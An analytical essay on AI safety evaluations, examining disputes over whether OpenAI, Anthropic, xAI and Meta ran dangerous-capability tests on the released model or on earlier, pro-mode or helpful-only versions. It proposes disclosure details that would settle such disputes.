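The difference between the checkpoints probably didn't change the decision to release. OpenAI had rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. The rules at the time allowed it to release any model rated medium or lower after mitigation, so the released o1 would have been blocked only if it had reached "high" in some area. Mowshowitz himself said a "high" rating would surprise him, but "medium" ratings in more areas wouldn't.

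OpenAI reported its next model more carefully. In the o3-mini system card of January 31, 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it had used a near-final checkpoint for red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants, and the launched checkpoint for everything else. It described the training between the two as small improvements on the same base model and judged that the near-final checkpoint's results remained valid.

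That arrangement is practical because automated tests are easy to repeat on a new checkpoint, while tests that need people take weeks to organize. However, OpenAI gave no measurement of how much the two checkpoints differed, so readers had to trust its statement that the improvements were small.

### Results carried over to "pro" modes

Several later disputes concerned the same set of weights used in two ways. OpenAI's "pro" modes use what the company calls parallel test-time compute. Users generally understand this to mean that the model works through a problem several times at once and the system picks or combines the results. This can improve the answers without changing the weights.

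When OpenAI launched o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the o3 system card because the underlying model was the same. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that it is called a *system* card because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, it should have said so. Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro's own results on the charts.

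Brundage's criticism is about candor as much as testing, and it seems right. "The underlying model is the same" describes the weights, but a reader could easily take it as an assurance that the tests had been repeated, which they had not.

OpenAI was more explicit in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which called the safety results for the ordinary reasoning model "strong proxies" for the pro mode and stated that OpenAI had not rerun those evaluations. The company measured the pro mode separately only for biology, on the grounds that parallel computing can raise some scores and the ordinary model was already near the High threshold.

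Whether an ordinary score is a good proxy depends on how the test counts attempts. If a model succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 12, this comes to about 93%. For GPT-5's hacking exercises, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts worked. A pro mode that made 12 attempts and had to choose one would be unlikely to do much better, because it might choose a wrong one. The ordinary score is therefore a reasonable proxy for the pro mode's score on that test, but a poor one on a test that counts only a single answer, where its extra attempts could add a lot.

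A more recent complaint came from Parv Mahajan and a co-author, who accidentally spent about $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro version did noticeably better. On questions about figures, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 without using the tools that Opus had used. They looked for OpenAI's safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro to compare with their own and found none.

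The same thing happened in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names only the ordinary version in its title. Mahajan and a co-author argued in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world (the "state of the art", or SOTA) for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, and that the public had no safety results for it.

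Commenters pointed out that the Pro versions were probably the same model with extra software around it, and the authors added a prominent correction. They had also missed the earlier complaints about o3-pro and GPT-5. They still recommended that a small independent team test such systems soon after release. One commenter suggested that OpenAI would probably reply that tests of the underlying model should already establish that it is safe whatever software a user builds around it. This principle is sound but works only if the testers tried software at least as good as OpenAI's own.

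The authors thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters covered it too. OpenAI had already applied its High-level cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.4, so better results for Pro could have changed the cybersecurity classification only by reaching Critical. Pro's results mattered more in any area where GPT-5.4 had not reached High.

OpenAI partly addressed the complaint the following month. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) again calls the ordinary results strong proxies, but includes separate Pro results where the company thought the setting could matter. One of these was a test of general biochemistry:

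| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30.97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.32% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.26% |

On this test, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added 1.35 points, and turning on pro mode added another 6.94, about five times as much. A proxy can score several points too low and still lead to the right decision if the threshold is far enough away. Here the extra points didn't change the conclusion, because OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate only if the score jumped by 30 points. Even measured relative to GPT-5.4's score, Pro's gain was about 27%.

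### The August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in two other products, Codex and ChatGPT Work. As a result, two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them by month and explains what the company retested in each area.

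For biology, OpenAI repeated all four tests for its High threshold and two of the three for Critical. It skipped the third, the AAV prediction task. Both models had already fallen below the threshold on the other two, and OpenAI's rule required a majority. The missing result could not have changed the decision under that rule. (The July version of Sol had scored 0.529 on it, against a threshold of 0.600.)

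For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints that it called representative. It said the final models had received no additional training "designed to advance cyber capabilities." This is more informative than the word "representative" alone, but it describes the purpose of the training, not its effect. General training in coding or long tasks could make a model better at hacking without anyone intending it. A short rerun of one hacking test on the final models would have measured the effect.

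OpenAI skipped the AI self-improvement tests, arguing that the new Sol performed about as well as the July version on "several intelligence evaluations". This is the weakest of the three arguments. OpenAI made an inability claim, that the updated models fell below High in this area, but its evidence came from a different checkpoint and from general tests that it didn't name. Its explanation also mentions only Sol. The conclusion may well be correct, since OpenAI presents the release as an update for ChatGPT rather than a leap in ability. But the August document alone doesn't show how close the July version was to the threshold, so readers can't judge how large an unnoticed improvement would have to be to cross it.

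### Without refusals but with less training

Expert trials that take weeks may delay the release if a developer waits for the final model before making a refusal-free version. Making it from an earlier checkpoint lets the trials begin sooner, but that version lacks whatever the model learns afterward.

Anthropic's experts and trial participants used an earlier helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5. The company called this version representative and expected it to have similar capabilities to the final model, but Anthropic had not directly compared the two. Only that comparison could have shown whether their capabilities were similar.

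The version rarely refused, but that doesn't make up for the training it had missed, which may have left it less capable than the final model. Suppose the final model could do 60 of 100 dangerous tasks but refuses 50 of them, while an earlier helpful-only version refuses none and can do 45. The helpful-only score of 45% may be much closer to the final model's true capability than the final model's score with refusals, but it is still 15 points too low.

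Further training might well reduce some of the weaknesses that people found in Mythos 5. Chemistry experts reported arithmetic errors, estimates that changed when they asked again, and a tendency to lose track of constraints in long sessions. In the biological trial, all five teams' plans had critical gaps. If the final model was better at keeping track of a long plan, these results made it look safer than it was.

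Results that SecureBio produced for GPT-5 show that the gap between versions can be large. SecureBio ran the same written biology tests on ordinary and helpful-only versions of two OpenAI models, and OpenAI published the averages:

| Test | GPT-5, ordinary (July 13) | GPT-5, helpful-only (July 26) | o3, ordinary | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 40.6% | 44.8% | 40.4% |
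| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 46.0% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 41.1% |
| World-class biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 47.3% |

Refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so they can't explain the differences. On the pathogen test, the helpful-only versions did 10.8 and 12.3 points worse than the ordinary ones, far more than the variation between SecureBio's ten runs. Both versions were also 4 to 5 points worse on text-only virology, and the o3 version was 8 points worse on molecular biology. In the other three comparisons, the helpful-only versions did about as well or slightly better.

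The GPT-5 helpful-only version also has the later date of the two, so a later date doesn't guarantee a more capable version. The helpful-only version may have branched off before some of the other training, or removing refusals may have reduced its abilities. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

This mattered most in tests where only the helpful-only version produced scores. The ordinary GPT-5 refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent and long-form tests. On a laboratory automation task, the helpful-only version scored 0.15, while experienced humans averaged 0.22. A version that had lost no ability might have matched the humans. A higher score would not have changed OpenAI's safeguards, because OpenAI had already decided to treat GPT-5 as High in biology, but it could have changed an outsider's view of how useful the model was in a laboratory.

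Testing a stronger helpful-only version of Mythos 5 could have changed only Anthropic's judgment about novel weapons, because Anthropic already applied its protections against known ones. Anthropic was less sure of that judgment than it had been for earlier models. Participants had seen that the earlier version was weak at open-ended ideation and at recovering from errors, and the judgment rested partly on those weaknesses. A gap in those skills like the one on SecureBio's pathogen test might have been enough to change the judgment.

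### Disputes over labels

Some disagreements are about what a developer meant by the name it gave the tested version. Bowen and colleagues objected to Anthropic's phrase "low-refusal" because the company didn't state how often the version refused. That rate can determine whether the company can say a model falls below a threshold. Suppose a model scores 40% with refusals counted as failures, on a test where the threshold is 50%. "Low" could mean that it refused 2% of the questions or 15%. At 2%, its true score could be at most 42%, but at 15% it could be as high as 55%, so the company couldn't say that the model falls short.

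A similar question arose with GPT-5.5, though OpenAI's account records no public dispute. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, received a representative launch checkpoint and another "with reduced refusals" for its biological tests. OpenAI reports that CAISI found no sign that capabilities relevant to national security had broadly increased over the GPT-5 *helpful-only* model. If the GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused more often than the older helpful-only one, the comparison would have favored the older model and could have hidden some progress. CAISI may well have checked for this, but OpenAI's summary gives no refusal rate for either version.

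Meta's phrase "without guardrails" was a clearer mistake, because the Llama 3.1 models it described still refused requests. Meta published the weights, so an attacker would use a version with the refusals removed, which Meta's tests left out. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta reported only that it had detected no "meaningful uplift" with its largest model. Bowen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the version tested had mitigations. They proposed that all companies adopt their definition of "pre-mitigation", under which a model refuses nothing.

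xAI states in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it ran every evaluation on a "near-final release checkpoint", but it doesn't describe what changed before the release. It also states that it removed safeguards to test dangerous capabilities, but doesn't specify which safeguards. The model had at least three: training on examples of refusals, a fixed system prompt with the safety policy, and filters on what users send. The system prompt and filters are easy to switch off, but the refusal training is part of the weights.

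Which checkpoint was tested affects how the results should be read. Grok 4 Fast solved 30% of a set of 40 hacking challenges without guidance, and under its safety policy it is supposed to decline requests to hack into computers. If the tested model still had its refusal training, some of the 28 failures could have been refusals. xAI does not report how many were. It concluded that Grok 4 Fast was somewhat less capable than Grok 4 in these areas and that the risk was low once the safeguards were back in place. The exact checkpoint matters less for the conclusion about risk than for the one about capability, because the risk conclusion depends mostly on the safeguards.

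Anthropic caused a different kind of confusion by giving one set of weights two names, Fable and Mythos. Two days after publishing the Mythos 5 card, the company corrected figures in three sections because they were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The figures came from capability tests of coding and office automation, which would seldom have triggered the filters for biology and cyberattacks, so the mistake probably made little difference. It would have been serious on a hacking test, because Fable passes hacking requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

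In the same correction, Anthropic described a change to one of Fable's safeguards, which now also sent requests to an Opus model. So Fable 5 behaved differently on June 11 than on June 9, although its weights were the same. Results could also depend on how a tester reached the model. Anthropic's apps automatically sent blocked requests to Opus, while the API just blocked them unless the developer had chosen otherwise. A tester who didn't track this could record an Opus answer as Fable's.

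### What would settle such a dispute

A developer could have prevented or quickly ended most of these arguments by publishing six details for each dangerous-capability test:

1. The checkpoint that took the test, and whether it is the one on sale. OpenAI did this for o3-mini.
2. The dates of the checkpoint and of the test. A product name isn't enough, as the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol show.
3. Any training between the tested version and the release, including general training that had nothing to do with the dangerous subject.
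4. The refusal rate on that test, with partial refusals and safe completions counted separately.
5. The filters, system prompt and other software in use, including any fallback to another model and any "pro" setting.
6. Scores for the tested version and the release on some of the same tasks.

The sixth is the most useful, because the others only help a reader guess how far apart the versions are. Let *s* be the score of the tested version, *t* the threshold, and *d* the most by which the release might plausibly do better. The dispute can change the conclusion only if

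*s* + *d* ≥ *t*

If a release scored 12 points higher than the version tested, as ordinary o3 did on the pathogen test, it would still be below a 50% threshold if the tested version had scored 30%, but above it if the tested version had scored 42%.

Both versions have to be tested on the tasks under the same conditions. SecureBio's text-only virology score for Grok 4 was 45.8%, while xAI reported 54.5% for Grok 4 Fast, which it considered the less capable model overall. Differences in testing methods probably explain much of the gap, so comparing the models by these two scores would be misleading.

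Repeating every test for each small update would be expensive, and OpenAI's practice with GPT-5 is a sensible compromise. It focused its extra testing of the pro mode on biology, where the ordinary model was closest to a threshold. A developer could choose tests for a new checkpoint in the same way and publish the results, good or bad. It can also help outside testers repeat their work. The GPT-5.5 checkpoints SecureBio tested differed slightly from the version OpenAI released two weeks after the tests ended, and OpenAI reported that SecureBio planned to rerun its evaluations on the released model.

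Security concerns could justify withholding some of this information, such as the details of a filter, but probably not a checkpoint's date or refusal rate.

### How common the problem is

These cases can't show how often developers test the wrong version, because most became known by chance or because developers disclosed them. Readers questioned the o1 results because a new model had scored below an older one. If the near-final checkpoint had scored slightly above o1-preview, probably nobody would have asked. Mahajan and a co-author found the gap in GPT-5.2 Pro's documentation after choosing the wrong model by mistake. Anthropic and xAI disclosed their own discrepancies.

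OpenAI appears in most of these disputes partly because it releases many models and describes them at length, which gives critics more to examine. If a developer publishes no safety results, critics can't dispute which checkpoint produced them. Comparing developers by the number of complaints would therefore make the more open ones look worse.

The cases also likely overrepresent tests of versions weaker than the release. People notice when a score looks too low for a model they have used. They have less reason to complain if a developer tested a stronger version, although that would also make the results inaccurate.

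To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would need to sample releases without regard to complaints and compare the tested and released versions of each. Evaluators inside the companies could do this if they have access to the saved checkpoints. Outsiders mostly can't, because they have access only to the version on sale, which the company may replace within weeks.
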